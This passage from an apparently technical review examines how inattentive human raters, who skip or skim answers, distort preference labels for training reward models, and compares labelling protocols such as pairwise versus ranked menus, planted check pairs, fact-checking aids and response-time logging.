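Dean (2022), in *Rational Inattention Lecture 1*, notes that models of consideration sets assume people either understand an option fully or learn nothing about it. He thinks this assumption suits choices among many simple options better than choices among a few complex ones. Comparing two long answers is a choice of the second kind, which favours Xing's approach for pairwise labels.

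The approaches overlap, however, because a person who weighs the effort of learning may decide to learn nothing about an option. *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets, and Stochastic Choice* (Caplin, Dean and Leahy, 2019) proves that rational inattention leads people to consider only some of the options. Suppose the rater in the earlier example, who knew that one answer was 2 points better, now also thinks the longer one has a 60% chance of being better. If getting a unit of information takes effort worth 1 point, the rater reads, and picks the shorter answer 81% of the time when it is better. If it takes effort worth 10 points, the rater does best to choose the longer answer without reading either, so the shorter answer drops out of the consideration set. Kashaev and Aguiar also show that some special cases of rational inattention fit their model of random consideration sets.

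In Xing's model, an attention floor of two no longer guarantees that every label reflects the rater's true preference. A rater who always considers both answers can still choose the one with the wrong dosage in 45% of labels, or in most labels if a default favours that answer.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler model, in which a rater either judges a pair with full care or flips a coin. If careful raters pick the better answer 88% of the time, but only 13% of labels are careful, the better answer gets 55% of the labels. This is the same share as for the hidden dosage, so we can't tell from one pair which model is right.

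A pair with one obviously worse answer can distinguish a rater who often guesses from one who can't judge dosages. If one answer is gibberish, a rater who flips a coin 87% of the time will still pick it in over 40% of labels. The rater who can't judge dosages will almost never pick it, because gibberish takes no effort to spot. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) considers both kinds of rater and is about checking annotators with questions whose answers are already known. Easy questions of this kind will catch the rater who flips a coin but not the one who misses hidden errors.

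When every pair has the same number of labels, inattention can reverse the Bradley–Terry ranking only if it varies across pairs. If raters choose at random equally often on every pair, the better of any two options still wins more comparisons in total, so the ranking stays correct.

### Estimating attention together with the scores

Several recent methods try to estimate raters' reliability while learning the scores. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) gives each rater one reliability number, from 1 for a rater who follows the Bradley–Terry model, through 0 for one who answers at random, to −1 for one who tends to pick the worse answer. As in Xing's model, the labels depend only on reliability multiplied by the score gap, so doubling every score and halving every reliability leaves the label probabilities unchanged. The method therefore fixes the average and spread of the scores.

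Fixing the scale is enough here because each worker's number applies to every pair they label. A worker who often disagrees with the others on pairs with large gaps gets a low number, so the fit relies less on that worker's labels. But this assumes that a worker is equally reliable on all pairs. If every worker misses the dosage, they all look equally reliable, and the method does not correct the score.

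*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) relaxes this by letting reliability depend on context and learning that reliability alongside the scores. This could capture raters who do worse on medical questions in general. It would help less when attention depends on which two answers appear together, as in the three-answer example. *PEBS* (2026) instead adjusts the reward model for each rater, because pooling all raters produces an average that may match no actual rater.

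Methods that compare raters with one another may miss the shared strain that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe, because raters affected in the same way can still agree. Their labels are also less independent, so a thousand of them carry less information than a thousand fully independent labels would.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use evidence from outside the labels. They have a language model estimate how likely each human choice is to reflect a cognitive bias, such as judging a detailed story more probable than a less detailed version of the same story. The more likely the bias, the less weight the choice gets in training. The estimate depends on which answer the person chose, so a choice that avoids the bias on a tricky question keeps full weight.

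Horter and colleagues tested this on two sets of questions designed to trigger such biases, one with 205 questions and the other with about 30,000. They built the labels so that the biased answer won three times out of four. Systems trained with the adjustment chose the unbiased answer more often than those trained without it. This is encouraging, but the labels were artificial, every question had a known best answer, and the researchers used 20 checked examples of each bias to correct the language model's judgements.

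In Xing's terms, a cognitive bias is mostly a default, since it pushes raters towards a particular answer. Giving biased labels less weight makes sense because they favour the wrong answer. But labels on a hidden difference are still right slightly more often than wrong, so giving them less weight would leave the reward model with even less evidence about the dosage. A developer who used this method would therefore need to know whether the language model had found a bias or a hidden difference.

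## When raters choose from more than two answers

Raters are more likely to leave an answer unread when shown four answers than when shown two. Most reward models are still trained on pairs, so developers convert a choice among several answers into pairwise labels, including some for comparisons the rater may never have made.

### From one choice to several labels

If a rater picks the best of K answers, the pick gives K − 1 pairwise labels, each preferring the winner to one of the other answers. A full ranking gives K(K − 1)/2 labels, one for every pair. With four answers, a pick gives three labels and a ranking gives six.

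OpenAI's labellers for InstructGPT ranked between four and nine answers per prompt. Lambert explains that labels from the same prompt are so closely related that a reward model overfits if developers shuffle them into the dataset as separate items. OpenAI kept each prompt's labels together and averaged their penalties so that a ranking of nine answers counted no more than a ranking of four, though averaging doesn't correct wrong labels.

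The appeal of having raters rank several answers at once is efficiency. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) uses an AI model to supply the rankings and tests whether one ranking request per round of training can replace four or eight pairwise requests. An AI model can at least process every answer it receives, whereas a person who ranks five answers may not have read them all.

### Who uses larger menus

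In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early study of preference training for language models, paid labellers picked one of four texts. The researchers agreed with each other on about 60% of these choices, but with the labellers on only 38% for one task and 46% for another. Guessing would give 25%. They note that many of the texts were similar and had no clear winner. Agreement would also be lower if raters didn't read every text, and the study can't separate the two causes.

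Annotators for the Community Alignment dataset also pick one of four. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, they earned $28 to $90 an hour and were told to read each response carefully, scroll all the way down and remember that there were two scrollbars. In training, 9.4% of tasks were attention tests in which only one response was relevant to the prompt. These tests catch people who click at random, but not people who stop reading once they find a suitable answer.

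The same team used the conversion in its training experiments, with an AI judge in place of people. The judge compared all six pairs of answers before the team named a winner and recorded three labels, so each label came from an actual comparison. A person who picks one answer from four may not have compared it with each of the others.

Rankings are also common in recent work. In *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), about 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked four answers to each prompt. In a follow-up, participants ranked three answers, and the researchers broke the rankings into pairs to test a scoring method. For *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), three annotators with PhDs ranked sets of two to four long reports. The top report in each set became "Chosen" and the rest "Rejected". A reward model passes an item only if it scores the chosen report highest. If the annotators overlooked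 a better report, a reward model that correctly scored that report highest would fail the item.

*Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) covers a ByteDance model that handles images and text. As a precaution, the developers filter out similar answers and balance the lengths of the rest before people compare them, which makes length less useful as a shortcut. But they also show annotators a provisional ranking from their latest reward model, to save time. An annotator in a hurry could check only the top two answers, and an answer that the old reward model undervalued would then stay undervalued in the new one.

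### Four false labels in eighteen

Suppose four answers rank A, B, C, D from best to worst, and each rater considers two of them at random and picks the better one. The six possible pairs are equally likely:

| Answers considered | Pick | False labels after conversion |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | A | none |
| A, C | A | none |
| A, D | A | none |
| B, C | B | B over A |
| B, D | B | B over A |
| C, D | C | C over A, C over B |

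Six picks give 18 labels. Only six of these record a comparison that a rater made, and all six are correct. Of the other 12, eight happen to be correct and four are false.

A wins three picks, B two and C one, so A beats B 3 to 2 in the labels, A beats C 3 to 1, and B beats C 2 to 1. D never wins and ends up last. A Bradley–Terry fit still puts the answers in the right order, although the size of the gaps depends on how the raters shortlisted as well as how good the answers are.

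The developer would not be able to tell from these labels that raters had skipped some answers. When everyone sees the same menu, the converted odds of one answer over another are the ratio of how often each was picked. Such odds always fit a single set of scores, so a check for cycles finds none, whichever answers the raters skipped.

Full rankings produce a larger share of false labels here. If the rater puts the two considered answers on top, in the right order, and guesses the order of the other two, the six cases give 36 labels. On average, 15 of these are false, or 42% instead of 22%. The better answer still wins each pair 58% of the time, so enough data would again recover the order.

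Shortlisting does more harm when it is systematic than when it is random. Suppose raters always consider only the two longest answers, and these are C and D, the two worst. Every rater picks C, and each pick is recorded as three labels, C over A, C over B and C over D. The first two labels are false, and more raters would repeat them. The reward model therefore scores C above the two best answers.

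If length is unrelated to quality, the two longest answers are on average no better or worse than the rest, and the share of false labels is again 4 in 18. But the longer answer is preferred in 83% of the labels, because the rater's pick is always labelled better than two shorter answers that nobody read. A reward model that generalises from such labels would learn to favour length. Counting only false labels would not distinguish this dataset from one with random shortlisting.

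### When similar answers split the vote

Larger menus can distort a reward model even if raters read every answer. In an early demonstration, *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) simulated a population in which 60% of people prefer concise answers, 40% prefer verbose ones, and nobody cares which answer they get within their preferred type. Standard training produced a system that wrote concisely when each simulated person chose between two answers, but verbosely, against the majority's preference, when the menus were larger.

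The cause is an assumption called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which holds that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is on the menu:

P(x chosen from S) ÷ P(y chosen from S) is the same for every menu S that contains both x and y

Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) fails when a menu contains similar answers, because they split the votes of people who like that type of answer. Xu and colleagues consider a menu of two concise answers and one verbose answer. The 60% of people who prefer concise answers split evenly between the two, so the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. A reward model that assumes IIA has to score the verbose answer higher than either concise one, by ln(40/30), or about 0.29. If people had seen just one answer of each type, the concise one would have won by 60 to 40 and scored about 0.41 higher.

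A system that already writes well makes this worse, because it fills the menus with similar good answers that compete with one another. In the simulation, the starting system wrote concisely 80% of the time. A formula that Xu and colleagues prove implies that, at this rate, concise answers need support from more than 66% of people to come out ahead in menus of four, compared with 50% in pairs.

Xu and colleagues suggest that converting each choice into pairs might be more robust, but warn that this could have other flaws. It doesn't help in their example, where 40 out of 100 people pick the verbose answer and 30 pick the first concise one. The converted labels still favour the verbose answer by 40 to 30. In their general set-up, the conversion also favours verbose answers under the same condition as the original method.

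Full rankings solve the problem of split votes. The 60 people who like concise answers would rank both concise answers above the verbose one, which restores the 60–40 majority in each pair. But as the 42% figure shows, rankings do more damage than picks when raters rank answers they haven't read. A developer choosing between the two methods needs to know which problem is larger.

Real menus contain similar answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* also reports a survey in which 15,000 people chose among four answers, three selected to express different values and one that was the Llama model's default. The default usually leaned the same way as one of the other three, and Americans chose it 61% of the time. The main analysis leaves out choices of the default. Under independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), this does not bias the results, but if the default drew its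 votes mostly from the answer it resembled, the remaining choices understate support for that answer's values. The paper also reports results with the default included, which shift towards one of those values.

For the dataset itself, they prompted the model to write answers that express diverse values. OpenAI did something similar in the study behind *CoVal*, generating three answers to cover different opinions and adding one from GPT-4o. Varied answers should reduce vote-splitting, but they don't help when a rater stops after reading two. They may even make stopping early a bigger problem, since the unread answers are less likely to resemble the ones the rater saw.

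### Training on the whole choice

A developer can skip the conversion and fit a model of the choice from the full menu. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) proposes a general method for this, called Ranked Choice Preference Optimization. Like direct preference optimisation (DPO), it trains the system without a separate reward model. It accepts either the best answer from a menu or the top few in order. Tang and Feng tried it with two choice models.

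The multinomial logit extends the Bradley–Terry model to larger menus. An answer's chance of being picked is the exponential of its score, divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores on the menu. For a top-two ranking, the model applies the same rule again to the answers that remain after the first pick. It assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), so it also has the problem of split votes.

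The other model, Mallows-RMJ, uses only the ranking of the answers. Each step down the ranking multiplies an answer's chance of being picked by a number φ between 0 and 1. If φ is one half, the four answers in a menu get 53%, 27%, 13% and 7% of the picks. The odds of picking A over B are 2 to 1 when they appear alone and 4 to 1 when an answer that ranks between them is added to the menu, so this model does not assume IIA. It would still rank the verbose answer first in the three-answer example, because that answer gets the most picks.

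Neither model was designed for unread answers. Tang and Feng assume that the menu affects choices only through the answers' scores, so length and position can't determine which answers a rater considers. Yet for single picks, the Mallows-RMJ formula is identical to a special case of Manzini and Mariotti's model of random attention, in which raters overlook each answer with the same probability φ and look again whenever they have overlooked them all. Tang and Feng interpret φ as a measure of how much rankings vary, but the data would look the same under either interpretation.

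That special case is the mild one, in which shortlisting doesn't change the order of the answers. φ can differ between prompts but not between answers to the same prompt, so the model can't represent raters who read only the two longest answers. Its training penalty also compares the chosen answer with every rejected one, including any that nobody read.

Tang and Feng's experiments used menus of up to five answers. The table gives results for an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama on AlpacaEval 2. In this benchmark, an AI judge compares a system's answers to 805 questions with GPT-4 Turbo's answers. The last column adjusts for the judge's tendency to favour longer answers.

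| Training method | Data used from each menu | Win rate | Length-adjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24.4% | 24.8% |
| DPO | one pair | 40.2% | 41.2% |
| DPO | all pairs implied by the top two | 38.5% | 33.0% |
| Multinomial logit | best answer | 48.1% | 41.3% |
| Mallows-RMJ | one pair | 48.7% | 39.3% |
| Mallows-RMJ | best answer | 51.2% | 39.2% |
| Mallows-RMJ | top two | 53.0% | 42.0% |

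Using all the pairs implied by the top two answers did worse than using one pair, which is good reason to doubt that more derived labels are always better. The best method beat ordinary DPO by almost 13 points, but about two thirds of that gain came from changing the model while still training on pairs. After adjustment for length, less than one point remains. Ranking three or four answers instead of two brought no further gain on this test, perhaps because, as Tang and Feng suggest, lower-ranked answers are harder to tell apart.

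These results do not test shortlisting, because a reward model supplied all the training labels by scoring every answer. Ranked choice training may well make better use of careful rankings, but it has no way to detect careless ones.

### Removing answers to see what changes

Larger menus do have one important advantage. Unlike pairs, they can produce choice reversals, which reveal preferences if the rater uses an attention filter.

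Four answers form 11 menus of two or more: the full set, four sets of three and six pairs. Suppose again that A is best and D worst, and that D is the longest, followed by C, B and A. A rater who always reads the two longest answers on the screen would choose as follows:

| Menu | Answers read | Pick |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | C, D | C |
| A, B, C | B, C | B |
| A, B, D | B, D | B |
| A, C, D | C, D | C |
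| B, C, D | C, D | C |
| Any pair | both | the better one |

Removing D from the full menu changes the pick from C to B, so the rater prefers C to D. Removing C from {A, B, C} changes the pick from B to A, so the rater prefers B to C. The rater therefore ranks B above C and C above D. Converting the pick from the full menu into pairwise labels would have produced the incorrect label C over B.

No reversal shows where A belongs. The rater reads A only in pairs, and to use those pairs the developer would have to assume that the rater considered both answers. With that assumption, the six pairs alone give the correct ranking. For this rater, a developer would do much better to collect pairs than to convert picks from four answers into pairwise labels.

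If the rater instead starts by eliminating answers on one criterion, the switch from C to B shows only that D had kept B off the shortlist.

A single switch could also be a change of mind, as in the repeat judgements in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. A sound test therefore needs a control group that sees the full menu twice, so the developer can check whether removing D causes more switching than repetition alone.

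Different groups of raters can also see different menus. Suppose C gets 40% of picks from the full menu and 30% when D is missing. If every rater has a stable preference and an attention filter, at least 10% of raters would pick C from the full menu but something else without D, and those raters prefer C to D. This inference requires the groups to be similar, but raters within a group can have different preferences.

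Such a fall in C's share would also help to distinguish shortlisting from split votes. If people have stable preferences and read every answer, removing one answer can't lower another's share, even if people disagree or the answers are similar. A fall therefore means that some raters didn't read every answer or didn't have stable preferences. The cause might not be shortlisting, since a poor answer can make a similar but better one look good by contrast.

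### Cost and repeated exposure

A rater sees 12 answers across the six pairs, counting repeats, and 28 across all 11 menus. If replies are the average length in NVIDIA's dataset, reading every answer each time it appears would take about 33 minutes for the menus, compared with 14 for the pairs. At the Community Alignment rates, the menus would cost roughly $15 to $50 for one rater on one prompt.

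A shorter version shows the rater the full menu, then repeats it three times, each time leaving out a different one of the three unchosen answers. The rater sees 13 answers in total, about as many as in the six pairwise comparisons. In the example, this version would find the reversal that establishes that C is better than D, but miss the one that establishes that B is better than C.

The bigger difficulty is that raters remember answers from earlier menus. Someone who first reads B in {A, B, C} may then consider it in the full menu, even if they would normally have skipped it there, so the later choice would no longer show what they would consider on a first look. They may also repeat an earlier choice to seem consistent, which would hide a reversal. Varying the order of the menus would spread these effects across the menus but not remove them.

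In the follow-up study by Hitzig and colleagues, 685 of the roughly 1,000 original participants returned to rank new sets of answers to prompts they had already rated. The scoring method predicted their pairwise preferences a little over 60% of the time, about as well as it did for 297 newcomers. Earlier exposure apparently made little difference to its accuracy. But the researchers replaced answers instead of removing them, so the study doesn't test the effect of removal. Memory could also still affect which answers people choose to read.

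Giving each menu to different raters avoids the memory problem but takes many more people. To reliably detect a fall in an answer's share from 40% to 30%, a developer would need about 350 raters for each of the two menus. No prompt in a typical dataset has that many. Developers could instead pool results across prompts, starting with the 2,582 prompts in the Community Alignment data that at least ten people have already judged. New raters could see the same answers with one removed, such as the longest of those that few people chose. The pooled result would show whether removing an answer tends to lower the shares of particular kinds of answer, but it would seldom show which of two individual answers is better.

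## Which labelling protocols make shortlisting harmless

No protocol will make every rater read every word, so a developer has to decide which errors matter. Shortlisting can be harmless in three senses:

- Right order: the reward model gives the higher score to whichever answer raters would prefer after reading both in full.
- Right gaps: the scores also match those that full reading would produce, apart from a common factor and a constant.
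- Known error: some labels are wrong, but the developer can detect this and put an upper limit on how many.

If the differences between the options' scores are correct, their ranking is also correct. Knowing the error rate is a separate matter, because scores can rank the options correctly even when no one can confirm it.

A developer who keeps only the highest-scoring answer to each prompt just needs the scores to be in the right order. Reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between scores, because it trades a gain on one prompt against a loss on another. Random guessing that is equally common on every pair preserves the order but not the gaps. If raters flip a coin on 20% of labels, true gaps of 1, 2 and 4 shrink to 0.78, 1.42 and 2.05, because the coin flips keep either answer's share of the labels in a pair below 90%.

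Developers have little evidence to guide them. Lambert considers interface design more art than science because few people have studied how small changes affect raters. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) recommends treating labels as survey measurements, which depend partly on how the question was asked.

### Making raters examine both answers

A developer can show raters one answer at a time and ask them to judge each before comparing them. This is meant to secure an attention floor of two. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), annotators first check each answer separately for factual grounding, safety and format, then compare the candidates side by side. They also see reference notes and an analysis of the user's intent generated by the model being trained. If this analysis is wrong, it could mislead every annotator in the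 same direction.

No published test seems to compare labels on the same pairs with and without separate judgements. Support for separate judgements comes from theory and from the eye-tracking study by Lopez-Cardona and colleagues, in which people who had to rate each answer engaged with both. Showing the answers on separate screens also strains memory, and Chang and colleagues found that workers tended to prefer the answer in front of them. Showing both answers again for the final choice should reduce that problem.

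Randomising the order in which raters see answers reduces the remaining bias. The interface in *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (2025) randomises both the sequence of pairs and which report appears on the left, and raters judge several criteria before making an overall choice. Suppose raters give the first answer they see a bonus of 0.5 in log odds, and the better answer would otherwise lead by 1. The better answer then wins 82% of the time when it comes first and 62% when it comes second. The average is 72%, which corresponds to a gap of 0.94, close to the true gap of 1. If a developer always put the new model's answer first, the whole bonus would be added to that model's score.

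A minimum time should apply to each answer separately, not to the pair. NVIDIA's average reply is about 280 words, which takes a little over a minute to read at 240 words a minute. A timer can't make raters read, but it ensures they save no time by skipping an answer.

Comprehension questions give better evidence of reading. After choosing, a rater might have to say which dose each answer recommended. Asking afterwards avoids steering the choice, and asking on a random tenth of tasks limits the extra work. The questions should cover unpredictable parts of the text, or raters will learn where to look. This too rests on theory, and more general attention checks have a mixed record. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) used them when 468 crowdworkers assessed AI assistants' responses, yet the agreement between each worker and the average of the others was only 0.32, where 1 would be perfect. The paper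 suggests that workers may have lacked knowledge of the subject or spent too little time on each task, and a check that catches random clicking would not detect either problem.

Using shorter answers may be the easiest remedy for shortlisting, but a reward model trained only on short answers has to extrapolate to score long ones, and those scores may be unreliable.

### Letting raters decline to choose

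A forced choice produces a label even when the rater has no preference. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, simulate a robot that learns to avoid side effects such as breaking a vase. In one format, a simulated person picks the safer of two actions. If both are unsafe, the person picks one at random, and the robot records that action as acceptable.

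Giving raters three extra options would separate these cases. "Tie" should mean that the answers are about equally good, "neither" that both are unacceptable, and "cannot tell" that the rater lacks the knowledge or time to judge. A developer could use a tie to move the two answers' scores closer together, and send "cannot tell" pairs to an expert.

Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) report one of the few experiments on options such as ties and "I don't know" in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*. They assigned 360 people to six interfaces. In each group, half judged summaries of news articles and half judged colour adjustments to photos. Some people rated results and others compared or ranked them, and everyone could answer "I don't know". Among people ranking summaries, those who could not declare ties used "I don't know" more often than those who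 could. So a developer who offers only one of these options can't tell whether raters who choose it think the results are equally good or don't know which is better.

Raters also differ in how readily they decline to choose. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert judgements of aesthetic quality, annotators declared ties on between 0% and 25.7% of pairs. Those who declared more ties agreed less with the group's overall ranking, and the researchers infer that excessive ties hide real differences in quality. They may be right, but an annotator who reports seeing no difference may also be more honest than one who guesses with the majority. It is therefore better to compare the same rater's rates of declining than to compare rates between raters.

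These options record a rater's ignorance only when the rater is aware of it. Someone who doesn't notice a wrong dosage will not answer "cannot tell", because they don't realise they are missing anything. They will probably declare a tie, and a developer who trains on that tie will train the reward model to treat the two dosages as equally good. Developers should therefore recheck ties on safety-relevant prompts.

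### Comparing ratings, pairs and rankings

Accept-or-reject tasks on single answers can help estimate how often raters overlook an answer, provided raters pay it the same attention when it appears alone as when it appears in a pair. These tasks also show when both answers in a pair are bad. However, raters apply different standards. When the annotators in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* scored items one at a time from 1 to 5, each annotator's average score fell between 2.30 and 3.65, and the share of scores that were 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. A developer should therefore compare each rater's acceptances with the same rater's pairwise choices.

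The same annotators agreed more when they compared pairs than when they gave scores. The correlation between an annotator's ranking and the group's ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 with pairs, and from 0.71 to 0.87 with scores. This is an advantage for pairs, but agreement would also be higher if annotators shared a shortcut that is easier to apply to two items at once. Agreement also depends on which pairs are chosen. In a small test in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people agreed on 95% of comparisons, which the paper attributes partly to large differences in quality between the items.

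Ranking yields more comparisons per task. Ou and colleagues found that ranking several results took longer than comparing two, but no longer per result. They recommend a ranking that allows ties and lets people show how far apart the results are, mainly because it did best on people's own ratings and on the software's estimates of what people liked.

Their study also tested how the feedback formats affected the software's summaries. After each round, the software adjusted its settings to suit the person's feedback. The researchers compared their recommended interface with the other five on four automatic measures of how closely the summaries matched one written by a person. One of these 20 comparisons reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, the number expected by chance alone. The software discarded ties and "I don't know" responses from the comparison and ranking interfaces,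 so the experiment can't show what a system could learn from them.

Other comparisons of format have similar limits. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten experts tried pairwise and groupwise interfaces on a robot-control task. Two-thirds of the time with the groupwise interface, they had to follow the software's suggestions about what to compare, so any advantage could come from the choice of comparisons as well as the format. Studies by Dai and colleagues and by Ji and colleagues give better evidence of an effect on trained language models, but they tested separate labels for each criterion, not ways of making raters read the options.

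### Help with flaws that raters miss

When a rater reads everything and still misses the error, the remedy is to make the error easier to see. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this on sentences written by Google's Gemini model. Ten groups of crowdworkers judged whether each sentence was accurate. One group had no help, and the other nine had different kinds of help from an AI fact-checker, which searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence level.

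The fact-checker's verdicts were right 60.5% of the time on the 280 sentences about which it was least confident. Workers without help were right 69.3% of the time on the same sentences. Showing workers the search results with selected quotations, but no reasoning or verdict, raised their accuracy to 73.3%. No other kind of help brought a clear improvement.

Verdicts with reasons failed because workers trusted them too much. Workers who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than unaided workers when it was wrong. Quotations alone helped when the fact-checker's hidden verdict was right (79.3% accuracy, against 71.3% without help) and did no measurable harm when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). Another group saw one argument that the sentence was accurate and one that it wasn't. They did no better than unaided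 workers, and may have ignored both arguments.

For the pair with the hidden dosage, this suggests showing raters a quotation from a reliable source beside both answers, without naming the better one. The evidence is indirect, because Jain and colleagues' workers judged single sentences rather than comparing answers. A written critique that covers only one of the two answers, or identifies one as better, may give raters a new default.

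The benefit also disappeared with practice. By a later round, unaided workers' accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the difficult sentences, quotations no longer helped, and the full output with its verdict and confidence level made workers less accurate. Developers would therefore need to retest any assistance as raters gain experience.

People can also concentrate on the cases that are hard for an AI. The AI fact-checker alone was right on 87.7% of all sentences. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when a majority vote of unaided workers decided the 280 difficult sentences, and to 91.3% when the workers had the quotations. This division of labour saves much human time, but people never see the errors that the AI makes with high confidence.

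*DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tests an interface designed to help raters with the comparison itself. The interface splits each answer into short claims, links similar claims across the two answers and fades those that seem less relevant to the question. Each of 160 crowdworkers judged five pairs with this interface and five with an ordinary side-by-side view. Their choices matched the label in an existing dataset 66.3% of the time with the new interface and 61.6% with the ordinary view, but they took 18 seconds longer on average with the new interface.

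If these were the shares for one pair, the log odds would rise from 0.47 to 0.68. The number of labels needed falls with the square of the log odds, so the developer would need about half as many. That saving would easily justify 18 seconds on a pair of long answers.

However, the accuracy figures depend on the existing labels, which came from other people's judgements, so workers may have moved closer to what earlier raters chose without moving closer to the truth. Fading claims is also a kind of shortlisting, done by software before the rater starts. If the relevance model underrates a warning near the end of an answer, many raters will probably miss it. Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that the interface doesn't suit judgements of tone, style or coherence.

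Expert raters should notice more hidden flaws, though none of these studies compares experts with crowdworkers on the same pairs. Discussion may help experts share what they notice. *EditScore* (2025), a project on judging edited images, had experts work in pairs and discuss their rankings. In a controlled comparison with independent labelling, discussion raised the rate of full agreement on one criterion by 12.12%. If each expert has a 40% chance of spotting an error, independently of the other, at least one will spot it 64% of the time. But a confident expert can talk the other into a mistake, and after a discussion their labels are no longer independent.

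### Planting pairs with a known answer

The developer can use planted pairs to measure the errors that the protocols so far try to prevent. These are pairs whose better answer is already known, mixed in with the rest, and the developer counts how often raters choose that answer.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* recommends adding a few dozen to a hundred pairs that look like the rest and have a clear answer. The researchers choose candidates from the pairs on which an existing reward model is most confident, and suggest having experts check them. In most of the six datasets they examined, the reward model matched the human label on more than 90% of the pairs in the tenth where it was most confident.

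An experiment with 90 annotators compared these planted pairs with the usual survey check, an instruction such as "Please select the first option". For each method, it measured the gap in accuracy on ordinary pairs between annotators who passed every check and those who failed at least one. This gap was larger with realistic planted pairs, so they were better at identifying careful annotators than explicit instructions, which anyone who glances at the screen can spot.

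Pairs chosen by a reward model's confidence can fail to detect shortlisting, because the model may be confident in an answer that is longer, better formatted and more fluent as well as better. A rater who always picks the longer answer would pass on these pairs. The developer also needs to plant pairs in which the shortcut leads to the wrong answer, such as a short correct answer against a long mistaken one.

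Editing offers a cleaner design. The developer takes a good answer, makes a copy and changes one fact, such as the dosage. The two versions are otherwise identical, so raters who miss the change should pick each version equally often. This gives a simple estimate:

share of raters who noticed = share who picked the correct version − share who picked the altered version

If 60% of raters pick the correct version and 40% pick the one with an error, only about 20% noticed the error, assuming those who missed it split evenly. Placing some errors near the beginning and others near the end shows how far raters read. If 80% notice early errors but only 20% notice late ones, the labels mostly reflect the openings of the texts. This design follows from the theory of partial attention and needs testing on real raters. Errors may also be easier to spot in two near-identical texts than in two independent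 answers, so the test could overestimate how much raters notice.

If annotators' bonus depends on their answers to the planted pairs, they have a reason to work just hard enough to pass. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* proves that this makes the outcome of the test much less predictable than one would expect from ordinary statistics, even with many planted pairs. A developer who only wants to measure the error rate may do better not to tie a bonus to it.

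Showing raters the same pair more than once is a useful supplement, but it measures consistency rather than accuracy. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found that one person had rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. It also reports that such inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks. But a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative", or always picks the longer answer, will answer repeated pairs consistently.

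### Logging what raters do

*Preference Learning with Response Time* describes response times as taking almost no extra effort to collect, and Xing notes that labelling platforms typically record them already. For shortlisting, the software should log, for each answer, when and where it appeared on the screen, how long it stayed there and how far the rater scrolled.

A log of what appeared on the screen gives a lower limit on how often raters left text unread. If the end of one answer never appeared in 12% of tasks, raters missed some text in at least 12% of tasks. The true figure could be much higher, because people don't read everything that appears.

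Discarding every quick label would be a mistake. A rater can properly reject gibberish after one line, so some of the quickest labels are among the most reliable. Pairs with planted errors can help set a time threshold. If raters who spend less than 20 seconds on an answer almost never notice its planted error, labels given that quickly on similar pairs are worth checking.

### What doesn't help

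Collecting more labels of the same kind reduces random error but not a bias that raters share. Suppose an answer with the wrong dosage is so fluent that only 45% of raters pick the correct answer. With three raters, the majority is right 43% of the time. With 101 raters, it is right only 16% of the time, and with 1,001, almost never.

Agreement between raters doesn't protect against this, since raters who all choose by length will agree perfectly. Bonuses for agreeing with the majority may even encourage raters to adopt whichever shortcut they expect others to use.

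Choosing queries by uncertainty alone also wastes labels on differences that raters can't see. Xing advises developers to be especially suspicious of near-even splits on safety-relevant pairs. These pairs need a different kind of label, perhaps from an expert or from a rater who has quotations to consult. Anand and Saisubramanian's method comes closer because it chooses each query's format as well as its subject, weighing the information gained against the person's effort. But it assumes that people's feedback is accurate, so it would need some measure of raters' attention to handle hidden flaws.

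### Matching the protocol to the problem

| How an answer loses out | Protocol | What it can secure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rater never opens it | Judge each answer separately, then compare; log time on each | Right order, if raters read what they open | Theory and indirect eye-tracking evidence |
| The rater reads only the opening | Shorter answers; questions about later parts; planted late errors | Known error | Theory |
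| It appears in the worse position | Random order, with a log | Right order; nearly right gaps if the bias is small | Arithmetic |
| It is shorter or less confident | Planted pairs in which the shortcut picks the wrong answer | Known error | Theory; *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* tested planted pairs in general |
| It breaks one rule | A separate label for each criterion | Right order on each criterion | Comparisons of trained models by Dai and colleagues and Ji and colleagues |
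| The other answer's flaw is hard to see | Quotations for both answers; claim-by-claim view; experts | More labels for the better answer | Experiments by Jain and colleagues and Shi and colleagues |
| The rater skips it in a larger menu | Collect pairs directly; remove answers as a test | Right order, if raters read both answers in a pair | Theory |

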